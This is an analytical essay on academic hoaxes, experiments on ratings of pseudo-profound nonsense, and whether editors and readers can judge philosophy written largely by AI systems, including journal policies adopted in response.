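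The doctoral examiners differed in the same way. Roman Jackiw of MIT did not understand many points in Igor's thesis but approved it because the ideas might make sense and Igor knew the jargon. Ignatios Antoniadis approved Grichka's thesis after a quick and indulgent reading, then decided that its scientific language had hidden an ignorance of basic physics.

An internal report at the CNRS, France's national research agency, later found that the theses had no scientific value, and editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* said the paper in their journal should not have been published. Theoretical physics has a far more settled body of technique than cultural studies, and Hawkins and Baez could use it to show what was wrong, but several referees and examiners who could have used it too approved the work.

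### How does a hoaxer know that a paper is bad?

An author's intentions do not determine the quality of an argument. In *Sokal's Hoax*, the physicist Steven Weinberg imagines a trade union economist who sends a conservative magazine arguments against raising the minimum wage, though the economist believes these arguments are false. The magazine may not be wrong to print them, because they could still be good arguments.

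Cole read the paper on fat bodybuilding after the hoax had become public and came away agreeing with many of the field's arguments. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian (2021), in *Understanding the "Grievance Studies Affair" Papers and Why They Should Be Reinstated*, defend their methods but agree with Cole that the project should not be understood as a hoax and that the journal should restore the retracted article. That concession weakens the test considerably, because if the papers might deserve publication, accepting them was not clearly an error. Phipps adds that one thesis Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian presented as absurd, that heterosexual attraction needs critical examination, is a basic premise of gender studies.

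A hoax comes close to providing ground truth when anyone with the right training can confirm that the paper is wrong, as with Sokal's mathematics and Bohannon's graph. But if the paper is purely interpretive, the claim that it is bad remains the hoaxer's opinion, and the journal's reviewers may disagree.

Invented data also make it harder to tell what a hoax shows. The dog park paper claimed nearly a thousand hours of observation. When reviewers asked for more detail about the methods, the authors supplied it, and the reviewers had no practical way to discover that the observations never took place. Lagerspetz finds that papers with made-up results were the easiest to publish and classes the fabrication as plain lying, which can succeed in any field.

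In a 1996 letter to Lingua Franca, the philosophers Paul Boghossian (not the Peter Boghossian of the twenty papers) and Thomas Nagel wrote that referees must take an experimenter's report on trust, but that everything needed to assess a theoretical argument is on the page. By that standard, the acceptance of a fabricated field study reveals little about the referees' judgement. Three of the six papers accepted after peer review were theoretical, and these are better evidence, though their badness is also the most open to dispute.

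### Bad papers with no good ones beside them

Even if every hoax paper was worthless, the acceptances would show only that some bad work gets through. They wouldn't show how well journals tell bad papers from sound ones, because none of these hoaxers submitted sound papers for comparison. Suppose the grievance studies papers were all bad, so the journals accepted a third of the bad papers they decided on. If they also accept a third of sound papers, acceptance is no evidence of quality. If they accept 90% of sound papers, acceptance cuts the odds that a paper is bad by almost two-thirds.

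The hoaxers also didn't send similar papers to journals in other fields. They blamed a particular body of theory for the acceptances, but Lagerspetz points out that without a comparison nobody can tell whether hoaxes get accepted more easily in gender studies than in, say, economics.

Famous hoaxes are also a biased sample, because failed ones get little attention. Suppose twenty hoaxers each send an empty paper to a journal that accepts only one such paper in twenty. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the public will probably hear only about the successes. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2017, when Lindsay and Peter Boghossian wrote a hoax paper on the penis as a "social construct". A journal of masculinity studies rejected it, so they published it in a low-prestige journal that charged a fee. In Areo, they accept that much of the criticism of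 that attempt was legitimate.

They and Pluckrose defend the later project more carefully. They concede that it was not "particularly controlled" and say it does not show that peer review in general is broken or that everyone in these fields is corrupt. They base their case on how they succeeded, saying that they could always find something in the existing literature to cite for an outlandish claim and that reviewers often asked them to push their politics further. This is a reasonable way to study how a field argues, and the reviewers' reports provide richer evidence than a count of acceptances. But the hoaxers chose which comments to quote in their summary, and reviewers' advice on absurd papers needs to be compared with their advice on ordinary ones.

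### Good papers sent back

In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci published a test of the opposite error. They resubmitted twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each to the journal that had published it about two or three years earlier. They replaced the authors' names and universities with invented ones and lightly altered the titles and opening paragraphs. Editors or referees recognised three of the articles. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, in many cases for what referees called serious flaws in method.

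Nine articles are too few to show, even alongside the hoaxes, that journals accept bad papers and reject good ones more or less at random. These journals rejected about 80% of everything they received. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight of the nine 44% of the time, so the result is consistent with the articles having no advantage over an average submission. It is also consistent with a modest advantage. If each article had had a 30% chance of acceptance, the journals would still have rejected eight or more about 20% of the time.

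Critics also objected that Peters and Ceci had changed several things at once. Referees may have marked the articles down because they came from unknown institutions, or because the findings were no longer new. Resubmitting some articles under the original names would have helped separate these explanations. The only evidence that the articles were good was that earlier referees had liked them, so in some cases the mistake may have been the original acceptance rather than the later rejection. In the NeurIPS experiments, names and dates stayed the same, and the committees still often disagreed about which papers to accept.

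A better test would pair sound papers with versions that contain a planted error, keep the style and the authors' names the same, and send them to a random selection of journals. This is feasible in mathematics or biology, where an investigator can prove that the planted error is an error. In philosophy, the test would work for an invalid inference but hardly for a shallow idea.

### What imitation used to cost

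The grievance studies hoaxers spent ten months writing papers, finishing one about every 13 days. They needed that time to learn which authors to cite, which terms to use and which objections to expect, and their papers failed until they had. Sokal and the inventors of Benedetta Tripodi also had to study the writing they parodied. SCIgen's users didn't have to study anything, but its papers could get accepted only where nobody read them, and its fixed vocabulary made them easy for Labbé to find.

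Language models remove that trade-off. They can produce papers as easily as SCIgen did, in the style that took the hoaxers months to learn, and they can also revise a paper to suit a referee. One of the grievance studies reviewers praised the unusual care with which a manuscript had been revised in response to comments, and a model can now revise any manuscript that way, sound or empty. Nobody has to intend to deceive. A user who sincerely believes in a model's theory of spacetime is in much the same position as the Bogdanovs, and an editor who asked whether the paper was a hoax, as the editors at *Social Text* could have done, would learn nothing.

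Editors who reject crude work are using style as a quick first test, which stops working once everyone can produce polished work. Suppose 80 of every 100 empty submissions are crude and 20 are polished. A journal that rejects all the crude ones and accepts a third of the polished ones publishes about seven empty papers. If authors use a model to polish all 100, the same journal publishes about 33, even though its referees read as well as before.

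## Why do some meaningless statements seem profound?

The journal hoaxers could not rule out that their papers had some merit, and they submitted no sound papers for comparison. Psychologists have run simpler tests in which a computer strings impressive words together at random, so no author had a thought to express. Some of these tests also include real statements. But the participants judge single sentences instead of articles, and they are mostly students or paid online workers.

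### Two definitions of bullshit

Researchers in this area use "bullshit" as a technical term, taken from two philosophers who meant different things by it. In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Frankfurt argues that its essence is indifference to how things really are. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter cares only about the impression a statement makes. In Frankfurt's main example, Fania Pascal told Ludwig Wittgenstein from her hospital bed that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted, because she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt takes his complaint to be that she wasn't even trying to describe her feelings accurately.

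Cohen's *Deeper into Bullshit* examines bullshit in academic writing, where he thought the fault lay in the text, whatever the author had in mind. The kind that concerned him is obscure and *unclarifiable*, meaning that any attempt to make it clear produces something nobody would recognise as a version of the original. Sincere people can write it. Cohen calls a sentence by the philosopher Étienne Balibar, about dialectic and class struggle, a wonderful paradigm of bullshit, and adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker.

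Cohen's definition is more useful to a referee, who cannot observe an author's state of mind. If a language model wrote the text, it is unclear what there would be to observe. Wilson (2025) similarly argues in *Rethinking Bullshit Receptivity* that participants in the psychology experiments see only the sentence, so its random assembly by a computer cannot explain how they respond to it.

Cohen declines to define clarity but offers a test, which he credits to Arthur J. Brown. The test is to add or remove a "not" and see whether the sentence becomes any more or less plausible. "Newborn babies require constant attention" becomes absurd with a "not". "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", one of the psychologists' random sentences, seems just as plausible as "Wholeness does not quiet infinite phenomena". A reader who finds both versions equally plausible has not grasped a claim in either.

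The test has limits, some of which Cohen states himself. He offers it only as a sufficient condition for unclarity, so a sentence can pass and still be unclear, perhaps because it sounds warmer than its negation. The test also doesn't detect other academic failings, such as clear arguments with terrible logic or speculation that nobody could check.

Even as a sufficient condition, the test needs qualifying. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" is clear, yet exactly as plausible as its negation. Most people would also react the same way to a real theorem of quantum field theory and its negation, but only because they don't know the subject. The test therefore works best for readers who would understand the sentence if it had a meaning, and a novice may be unable to tell who those readers are.

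Poetry was a further difficulty for Cohen because a good poem may be impossible to clarify, so he exempted texts suggestive enough to stimulate thought. Frankfurt replied that Cohen could not leave "clear" undefined. According to Prospect's *It’s all bullshit* (2025), Frankfurt also objected that a text may seem obscure because it is original and complex, in ways that scholars will eventually explain. A referee who rejects everything obscure will reject some of those texts.

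### Four studies of random sentences

Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) ran the first experiments, reported in *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*. They use *pseudo-profound bullshit* to mean statements that seem deep but have no discernible meaning. They took ten sentences from two websites that insert random words into grammatical sentences. One site draws its words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, the bestselling author of *Quantum Healing*, and the other from a list of New Age vocabulary. A typical sentence was "Imagination is inside exponential space time events."

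In the first study, 279 Canadian undergraduates rated each sentence from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The mean rating was 2.6, between "somewhat" and "fairly" profound. About 27% of the students averaged above 3, and 18% averaged below 2.

Students with better vocabularies gave lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.37 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. Students who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of word problems with tempting wrong answers, also gave lower ratings (−0.33). Both relationships are moderate, with vocabulary accounting for about 14% of the variation in ratings.

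The mean of 2.6 is hard to interpret. Four of the five options were for sentences with some degree of profundity, and a bored student who always chose the middle option would average 3. The instructions also described the sentences as coming from "relevant websites" and asked students to consider what each might mean, but nobody told the students that a sentence might be meaningless.

For the second study, Pennycook and colleagues added ten more random sentences and ten tweets by Chopra, chosen for their vagueness. The 187 online workers rated the tweets slightly more profound than the random sentences, at 2.77 against 2.46. People who rated the random sentences higher strongly tended to rate the tweets higher too (a correlation of 0.88).

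In the third study, another 114 workers rated ten of the random sentences and the ten tweets alongside ten motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", and ten mundane statements, such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music". The quotations averaged 3.05, the random sentences and tweets together 2.72, and the mundane statements 1.44. Participants easily distinguished sentences that sounded deep from those that didn't, but were much worse at telling which of the deep-sounding ones had a clear meaning.

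The tweets probably made that second gap look smaller than it was. In the fourth study, 232 workers rated only random sentences and quotations, giving the sentences 2.29 and the quotations 3.13. Still, the quotations are an imperfect standard. The researchers found them through an internet search, and a reader could reasonably think the one about the wet person is trite.

### Were the readers lenient or undiscriminating?

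People may rate nonsense highly because they are generous with all their ratings or because they have trouble telling nonsense from profound statements. A referee may accept weak papers for similar reasons. To separate these explanations, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating of nonsense from their average rating of the quotations, and used the difference to measure how well that person told the two apart.

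Leniency clearly contributed to the high ratings. People who rated the nonsense highly also tended to rate the quotations highly, and 22 participants in the third study gave unusually high ratings even to the mundane statements.

It is less certain that good reasoners are better at telling meaningful statements from nonsense. In the third study, people who avoided common reasoning errors, such as the gambler's fallacy, had larger gaps between their ratings of the two, with a correlation of 0.23. In the fourth study the correlation was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, though it rose to 0.19 among people who did not report knowing who Chopra was. Pennycook and colleagues describe the support for their claim as modest. Good reasoners rated nonsense lower in all four studies, but this may be partly because they rated statements more strictly in general.

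Erlandsson and colleagues (2018), in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*, also consider the results on discrimination less conclusive, and warn that scores calculated by subtraction have scaling problems. For example, a reader who rates every sentence 1 and one who rates every sentence 5 both score zero.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the link with ability but have not resolved this question. In *Do people with higher IQ rate pseudo-profound made-up statements as less profound*, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) found a correlation of −0.28 between IQ and profundity ratings among 672 people. But they report ratings only for four nonsense statements, so participants with higher IQs may have been harder to impress in general. In *Abstract Thought Leads to Unparalleled Beauty*, Wood, Jawadi and Hengerer (2024) found that older adults did better than younger ones, partly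 because they had larger vocabularies. Other researchers have written similar scales for corporate jargon or asked language models to rate the original sentences.

### Nonsense in the language of physics

Physicists can confirm that a law is real, but there is no comparable way to check how profound an aphorism is. In *Individual differences in receptivity to scientific bullshit*, Evans, Sleegers and Mlakar (2020) replaced the central words of physical laws with random entries from a physics glossary, which produced phrases such as "magnetic sublimation through a stiff photon". Across three studies, 1,948 Americans rated how truthful such statements were, again from 1 to 5. Participants in the first two studies also rated ten real laws.

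The real laws received an average rating of 3.01 and the nonsense laws 2.75. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the real laws, which included a formal statement about heat and work, may have been too hard for the participants. If so, the experiment shows that people who cannot judge the laws at all rate everything near the middle, and that the more lenient among them give higher ratings to real and fake laws alike.

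The table compares these results with those of Pennycook and colleagues (2015) and Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016). The 2016 paper, *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio, Trump and Conservatism*, reused the sentences from the 2015 study.

| | Nonsense | Real statements | Gap | Correlation between the two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, third study (nonsense includes tweets) | 2.72 | 3.05 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
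| Pennycook and colleagues, fourth study | 2.29 | 3.13 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Pfattheicher and Schindler | 2.66 | 3.16 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Evans and colleagues (rated for truth) | 2.75 | 3.01 | 0.26 | 0.62 |

Leniency also carried over from one subject to another. Participants who rated the physics nonsense as truthful tended to find the New Age nonsense profound, with a correlation of 0.60. Evans and colleagues had expected no relationship or a negative one, because they thought admirers of science would dislike mysticism.

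In the third study, participants answered seven true-or-false questions about basic science, such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot. Their scores had no significant relationship with how truthful they thought the nonsense was. Expertise may still help, since someone can answer all seven questions correctly without knowing what sublimation is.

### Accepting first and checking later

One explanation for high ratings is that people accept statements by default. In *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (1993), Daniel Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Patrick Malone showed people crime reports in which some statements were marked as false. Readers who had to do a second task at the same time were more likely to believe the false statements afterwards, and recommended longer prison terms when those statements had made the crime sound worse. Gilbert interprets this to mean that people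 have to believe a statement for a moment to understand it, and that rejecting it takes extra effort.

Those false statements had a clear meaning, but Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people may treat meaningless ones the same way, first assuming that a sentence makes sense and only sometimes going back to check. This is plausible, but their four studies did not manipulate attention or effort, so they do not test it directly. If it is right, it helps explain why overworked reviewers would miss more mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues expect.

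### The guru effect

A second explanation is that listeners normally assume a speaker has a point and try to find it. When a text is obscure, the reader can conclude that the author writes badly or that the thought is too deep for plain words. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, argues that readers who trust the author tend to conclude that the thought is deep, so obscurity that would count against a stranger adds to a guru's reputation. The effect can then grow as each admirer takes other intelligent people's admiration as further evidence of depth and joins in, which resembles Nguyen's runaway echo chambers.

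Experimenters can test the part of Sperber's theory about trust by changing the name attached to a text. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed meaningless statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries and attributed them at random to a scientist or a spiritual guru. Participants rated the statements attributed to the scientist as more credible by 0.70 points on a seven-point scale, although the researchers had predicted no overall preference. The difference was in the same direction in every country.

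The scientist's advantage over the guru shrank by 0.21 points with each standard deviation of religiosity, so it would disappear only for people more than three standard deviations above the average. Because the researchers compared the two named sources only with each other, the result does not show whether the scientist's name raised the ratings or the guru's lowered them.

In *Are we more receptive to bullshit when it comes from a source*, an undergraduate thesis supervised by Pennycook, Brogden (2020) told some participants who a statement came from and told others nothing. The two groups' ratings did not differ reliably. The experiment by Hoogeveen and colleagues was far larger and deserves more weight, but it compared a scientist with a guru, not a named source with no source. Participants may rate a statement higher when it comes from a scientist than from a guru, and still rate it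 about as highly when no source is given.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and mathematics

Parts of a text can lend it authority, much as a name can. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings, some of them good and others that merely restated the finding. Half of the explanations included a remark about the brain that explained nothing further. Non-experts and students on a neuroscience course found the bad explanations more satisfying with the remark than without it, but neuroscientists did not.

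In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of research abstracts, some of which included an equation copied from an unrelated paper. People trained in the humanities and social sciences tended to rate abstracts higher when they included the equation, while people trained in mathematics, science or technology did not.

Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that in both lines of research only non-experts were susceptible, and they suggest that people rely on such cues when they cannot analyse the content. They add that pictures of brains may not have the same effect as words about them, because attempts to replicate the finding with images have had mixed results.

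### When long words lower the rating

Difficult language doesn't always impress readers. Daniel Oppenheimer tested this in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006). When he replaced ordinary words in graduate school application essays with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus, readers gave the applicants lower ratings. In another experiment, readers judged Descartes more intelligent based on the simpler of two translations of a passage, whether or not they knew he had written it.

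The two sets of results are compatible if readers consider why a text is difficult. An application essay has an ordinary message, so an obscure word looks like bad writing. Readers expect a statement about consciousness or thermodynamics to be hard, and they have no plain version in mind to compare it with. But the Descartes result doesn't fit well with Sperber's theory, which suggests that a famous name should have made the harder translation seem deeper. The guru effect may occur only when readers can't understand a text at all, not when they merely find it tiresome to read.

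### What if readers find a real meaning?

Dalton (2016), in *Bullshit for you; transcendence for me*, objected that Pennycook and colleagues had decided in advance that the sentences were empty. Dalton read "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" to a friend who had studied Tibetan Buddhism for more than a decade, and she found it interesting. In Buddhism, Dalton explained, "phenomena" are the passing thoughts and emotions that distract the mind, and contemplating wholeness can quiet them. A Zen riddle may look like nonsense and still prompt an insight. Dalton did not defend every sentence, and got nothing from one about "quantum soup".

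Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2016) answered in *It's still bullshit* that bullshit, as Frankfurt defines it, depends on how someone produces a statement, so a bullshit statement remains bullshit however much a reader gets out of it. They had assumed from the start that people would find meaning in the sentences. They also noted that participants had, on average, rated the real quotations higher.

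The researchers appeal to Frankfurt, but his account allows bullshit to be true or meaningful, so a person who finds some of it profound has not necessarily made a mistake. To show a mistake, the researchers need something like Cohen's definition, which concerns the sentence itself. Dalton's reading raises a difficulty there too, because Cohen exempts texts that are valuably suggestive.

Pennycook and colleagues also replied that if the highly rated sentences contained some meaning, thoughtful people should be less inclined to mark them down. To test this, they reanalysed the five highest-rated and five lowest-rated random sentences from their second study. Good reasoners marked down the top five more strongly (a correlation of −0.36, compared with −0.23 for the bottom five). This counts somewhat against Dalton, but the difference only just reached statistical significance, and the other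 measures in the reanalysis showed no consistent pattern.

A more direct test would be to have several people independently write down what each sentence means. If strangers could match the paraphrases to the right sentences, the sentences would have some shared meaning. If every reader wrote something different, the insight Dalton's friend found would have been her own. The same test would work on difficult philosophy, where admirers and sceptics often disagree about whether a passage means anything.

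### From single sentences to long arguments

These experiments are weak evidence of how often an expert would accept an empty paper. The participants spent seconds on each sentence, had no reason to care about the answer and chose a point on a scale instead of making a decision. An expert with a whole article could usually tell that a random sentence is meaningless by looking up how the author defines "wholeness", checking whether the word keeps the same meaning and asking what would follow if the claim were false.

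The immunity of neuroscientists and people with scientific training may not extend to philosophers. Neuroscientists can recognise an irrelevant remark about the brain because experiments have established a good deal about what brain areas do. Philosophers have no comparable stock of confirmed results, and in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments the order of the questions influenced them as much as it did everyone else. Even physicists have to apply their expertise for it to help, and Roman Jackiw came close to the charitable reading that Sperber describes when he approved Igor Bogdanov's thesis.

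Emptiness is also harder to spot in longer texts. Cohen distinguishes between sentences that are unclear in themselves, clear sentences whose point is unclear, and arguments in which it is unclear why one statement should support another. Experiments on isolated sentences cannot test the last kind of unclarity. Language models seldom write anything as garbled as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events", so a reader of their philosophy is more likely to find a series of clear sentences that don't form an argument.

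Wilson suggests a connection with the *illusion of explanatory depth*, people's tendency to think they understand how things such as zips work until they have to explain them. A referee could guard against this by restating a paper's argument without its special terms. An ordinary summary isn't enough, since two of the Bogdanovs' referees summarised papers that made no sense. A referee can also adapt Cohen's test to arguments by replacing a premise with its negation and rereading the conclusion. If the argument seems just as convincing, either it didn't depend on the premise or the referee has not understood what the premise was for.

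## Can readers judge philosophy written by AI?

### Picking out the real Dennett

Unlike the psychologists' random sentences, which contained no argument, passages written by a language model trained on a philosopher's books can take a position and give reasons for it. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) tested whether readers could tell such passages from the philosopher's own writing. They took GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than current ones, and trained it further on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for writing about consciousness and free will. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. For each question, they collected four of the model's answers without picking the best, and asked 425 people to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

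The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, above the 20% expected from random guessing but below the 80% the researchers had predicted. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well. The 98 ordinary research participants, who only had to say which answer came from an "actual human philosopher", scored close to chance.

If the experts recognised Dennett's answer with probability *r* and guessed the rest of the time, they would be right with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/5. A score of 51% makes *r* about 39%. Recognition probably varied a lot between questions. On two of the ten, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. With only 25 experts, this could happen by chance on a question where hardly anyone recognised Dennett's answer, so it doesn't show that the model's answer was more convincing.

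Failing to recognise an author is also different from failing to judge an argument. The researchers asked which answer was Dennett's, not which was best. An expert could choose wrongly because two answers were equally sound, while a fan could recognise Dennett's answer from a favourite phrase without following the reasoning. A good answer from the model might also have repeated an argument from Dennett's own books. To test whether experts could judge quality, the researchers would have needed to have them grade the answers without knowing who wrote them, and to include some answers with a flaw that everyone could confirm afterwards.

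### A philosopher who did not exist

Jianwei Xun first appeared in late 2024 as the author of *Hypnocracy: Trump, Musk, and the New Architecture of Reality*. Xun was supposedly a Hong Kong-born philosopher living in Berlin, and the book named the Italian essayist and publisher Andrea Colamedici only as its translator. The book argues that power now works more through the stories people consume and believe than through oppression.

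Victor Mair reports in Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* that the book sold thousands of copies. A speaker presented its main concept at a round table in Cannes in February 2025, and the Spanish newspaper El País covered the event. Academics at HEC, a business school in Paris, cited the book in their articles. Then Sabina Minardi, an editor at the Italian magazine L'Espresso, tried repeatedly to interview Xun and discovered that Colamedici had produced the book with two AI systems. Limón (2025) tells the story in *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, written for El País, which withdrew its earlier article.

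Minardi uncovered the deception by looking for the author; she had not found a fault in the text. Her discovery showed that readers were wrong about Xun, but it did not change how plausible the book's claims were. Emilio Carelli, the director of L'Espresso, asked whether it matters that AI helped write a book whose theses are correct or have at least started a serious debate.

Unlike the journal hoaxers, Colamedici did not set out to write something worthless. A commenter on Language Log quotes Colamedici as saying that the book expressed Colamedici's real beliefs. The book's main claim also passes Cohen's test of adding a "not". Someone could sensibly reply that power still works mainly through police and prisons, and readers would find one view more plausible than the other. Praise for the book therefore differs from a high rating for "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena".

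Some admirers still made the mistake of relying on a false biography, giving difficult passages the benefit of the doubt because they believed a specialist in media theory had written them. An experiment could measure how much the biography helped by giving some readers the chapters with the false biography and others the same chapters under Colamedici's name. The public reception is a poor substitute for this experiment, because people can repeat a catchy term at a conference without having assessed the argument behind it.

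It is also unclear how much of the praise the AI systems deserve. One commenter on the Language Log post argued that Colamedici was the author and Xun a pseudonym, since the ideas were Colamedici's. Mair thinks the name is not a pseudonym, because AI took part. If the commenter is right about the ideas, the book's success is stronger evidence of AI's ability to write up a theory than of its ability to think of one.

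### An article written mostly by Claude

In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a prominent journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article written mostly by an AI. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the text. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Goldstein compares his role to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some passages and corrected errors. The journal named him as the only author, and the article mentioned Claude in the acknowledgements.

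Goldstein said his goal was to discover new and important truths, and that using AI well helps people discover more of them. The journal's editor hoped the article would start a discussion. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes the editor as saying that journals might reasonably require more prominent disclosure and that readers' arguments could influence the journal's eventual policy.

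Eleven days after Goldstein's post, Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that the journal would prohibit AI-authored content. According to the article, associate editor Seth Lazar shared a statement saying that journals spread new knowledge and identify talented researchers, and that there are many other ways to spread knowledge but few to identify talent.

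This reason for the ban would apply even if Goldstein's article were excellent, so the ban is not evidence that the article was bad. The acceptance is weak evidence that Claude can write good philosophy, because one accepted article is not enough to estimate an acceptance rate, and because the journal accepted joint work by Claude and an expert. Goldstein chose the thesis and corrected errors that a user without his training might have missed.

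The journal *Ethics* refuses AI-authored submissions and requires authors to disclose other uses of AI, according to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*. BJPS (2026), a leading journal in the philosophy of science, adopted a policy in October that treats philosophy as something done "by persons, for persons" to cultivate understanding, not merely to produce truths. Its editors think it safer to be too strict than too permissive while AI is changing so quickly.

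The philosopher Daniel Greco also values understanding but draws the opposite conclusion. In a comment on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, he argues that a mathematical proof is valuable for the understanding it gives its readers, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that the same goes for a philosophy paper. Daniel Groll replied that people learn to appreciate philosophy largely by doing it, so if they leave more of it to AI, they may become worse at judging what the AI produces. Greco answered that plenty of people understand mathematics by working through proofs without expecting to prove anything new. That is true, but they can check their work against an answer, which philosophy students usually cannot do.

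### Is authorship evidence of quality?

Eric Schwitzgebel, who led the Dennett experiment, thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions because authorship is some evidence of quality. He grants that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but argues that readers have limited time and often cannot judge the details for themselves. They therefore need evidence about which texts deserve attention and trust, and a human expert's decision to write something provides it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes the argument at length.

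One reason is that writing takes effort, and people seldom spend months on an idea they think is poor. Suppose philosophers have 100 ideas for papers, 20 good and 80 poor. When every paper takes months, they write up 70% of the good ideas and 20% of the poor ones. When a model can write a paper in minutes, they submit all 100. The table shows the results if a referee accepts 60% of good papers and 30% of poor ones in both cases.

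| | Writing takes months | Writing takes minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers submitted | 14 | 20 |
| Poor papers submitted | 16 | 80 |
| Good papers accepted | 8.4 | 12 |
| Poor papers accepted | 4.8 | 24 |
| Poor share of accepted papers | 36% | 67% |

When papers take little effort to write, an accepted paper is much less trustworthy here, even though the referee is no worse. More good papers are also published, because authors no longer drop good ideas that they wrongly doubted. The effort of writing was useful only because authors had some ability to tell their good ideas from their poor ones. The Bogdanov twins worked hard on their physics, but their effort showed only that they wanted to publish it.

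Schwitzgebel's other reason is that an expert's phrasing reflects sensitivities the expert may not be aware of. Someone who reads a model's draft and agrees with it will tend to leave approximate words in place, and may never notice that they would have written something slightly different. An experiment could test this by having specialists write some passages and approve a model's version of others, then asking other specialists to look for errors in both. Until someone runs one, the claim is plausible but supported mostly by introspection.

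The argument also assumes that human experts think better than language models, a claim one commenter on the post disputed. If models come to write better philosophy than the average author, authorship will still be evidence, but in favour of the AI paper. Schwitzgebel does not call for philosophers to stop using language models altogether.

#### Objections

Dale Miller objected that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the paper. Whether he is right depends on how well referees tell good papers from poor ones. With the table's figures, readers who know only that the journal accepted a paper should trust it far less if writing took minutes. But if the referee accepted 90% of the good papers and 1% of the poor ones, poor papers would make up about 4% of those accepted if writing took minutes and about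 1% if it took longer, and readers could ignore the difference. The evidence on how often referees agree suggests that few journals are near that standard.

Matthew Braham asked whether people should refuse to read an AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem, or a convincing AI answer to the problem of why physical processes give rise to consciousness. A proof checker can confirm the mathematics, after which nobody needs to know who wrote it. But the answer about consciousness is "convincing" only in a reader's judgment, and the reliability of such judgments is in doubt.

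Eli Alshanetsky, who agrees with Schwitzgebel about the value of an expert's words, raised a more practical objection. Unlike plagiarism, AI writing leaves no source for an editor to trace, so a rule requiring human authorship would depend on authors' promises and editors' hunches. Alshanetsky fears that editors would then favour authors they already trust, and that anonymous review would suffer. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, adds that disclosing substantial help from AI damages an author's reputation, which discourages disclosure. Another commenter cited a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of about 75,000 papers disclosed any use of AI. If honest authors are the most likely to disclose, readers who mark down papers for disclosed AI use will penalise them rather than authors who hide it.

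#### How much effort to give a difficult passage

Beliefs about authorship also change how people read. One philosopher commenting under the name Meme described getting stuck on a passage by Claude and having no confidence that it made sense. With human authors, Meme had always assumed that a difficult passage was coherent and worth working through. Sperber's guru effect depends on the same assumption, so a reader who drops it will be harder to fool with obscure nonsense, but will also give up sooner on an AI argument that is difficult because it is new.

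Inframethodology's *Why I Refuse to Read the Paper David Gunkel "Co-Authored" with ChatGPT* argues that authorship also matters because a person who lets a model write a paper gives up responsibility for the text. A responsible author can answer questions about it. Lazar, quoted in Weinberg's *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (2026), makes a related point. He considers the conference for this new annual series especially important now that AI can produce a "superficially-plausible philosophy paper" in one attempt. At a conference, an audience can ask the author what would follow if a premise were false, and an author who has only approved a model's draft may not know.

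### What editors and referees have seen

Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, says AI-written papers have already flooded some philosophy journals. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, calls their quality dubious but expects AI systems eventually to drive a significant part of philosophical research.

Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher and journal editor, thinks AI could write a worthwhile paper. But of about a dozen submissions that Easwaran suspected were written by AI, only one seemed promising enough to send to a referee, and another went out before Easwaran became suspicious. Some included a formal apparatus that was never used, or promised an argument that never appeared. About half argued that AI cannot know things or testify to them. Greco, who has also seen such papers as an editor and referee, described some that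 say very little over many pages. Graham Harman refereed one in which at least half the sentences were essentially lists of terms. All three could have rejected these papers for their content without proving who wrote them.

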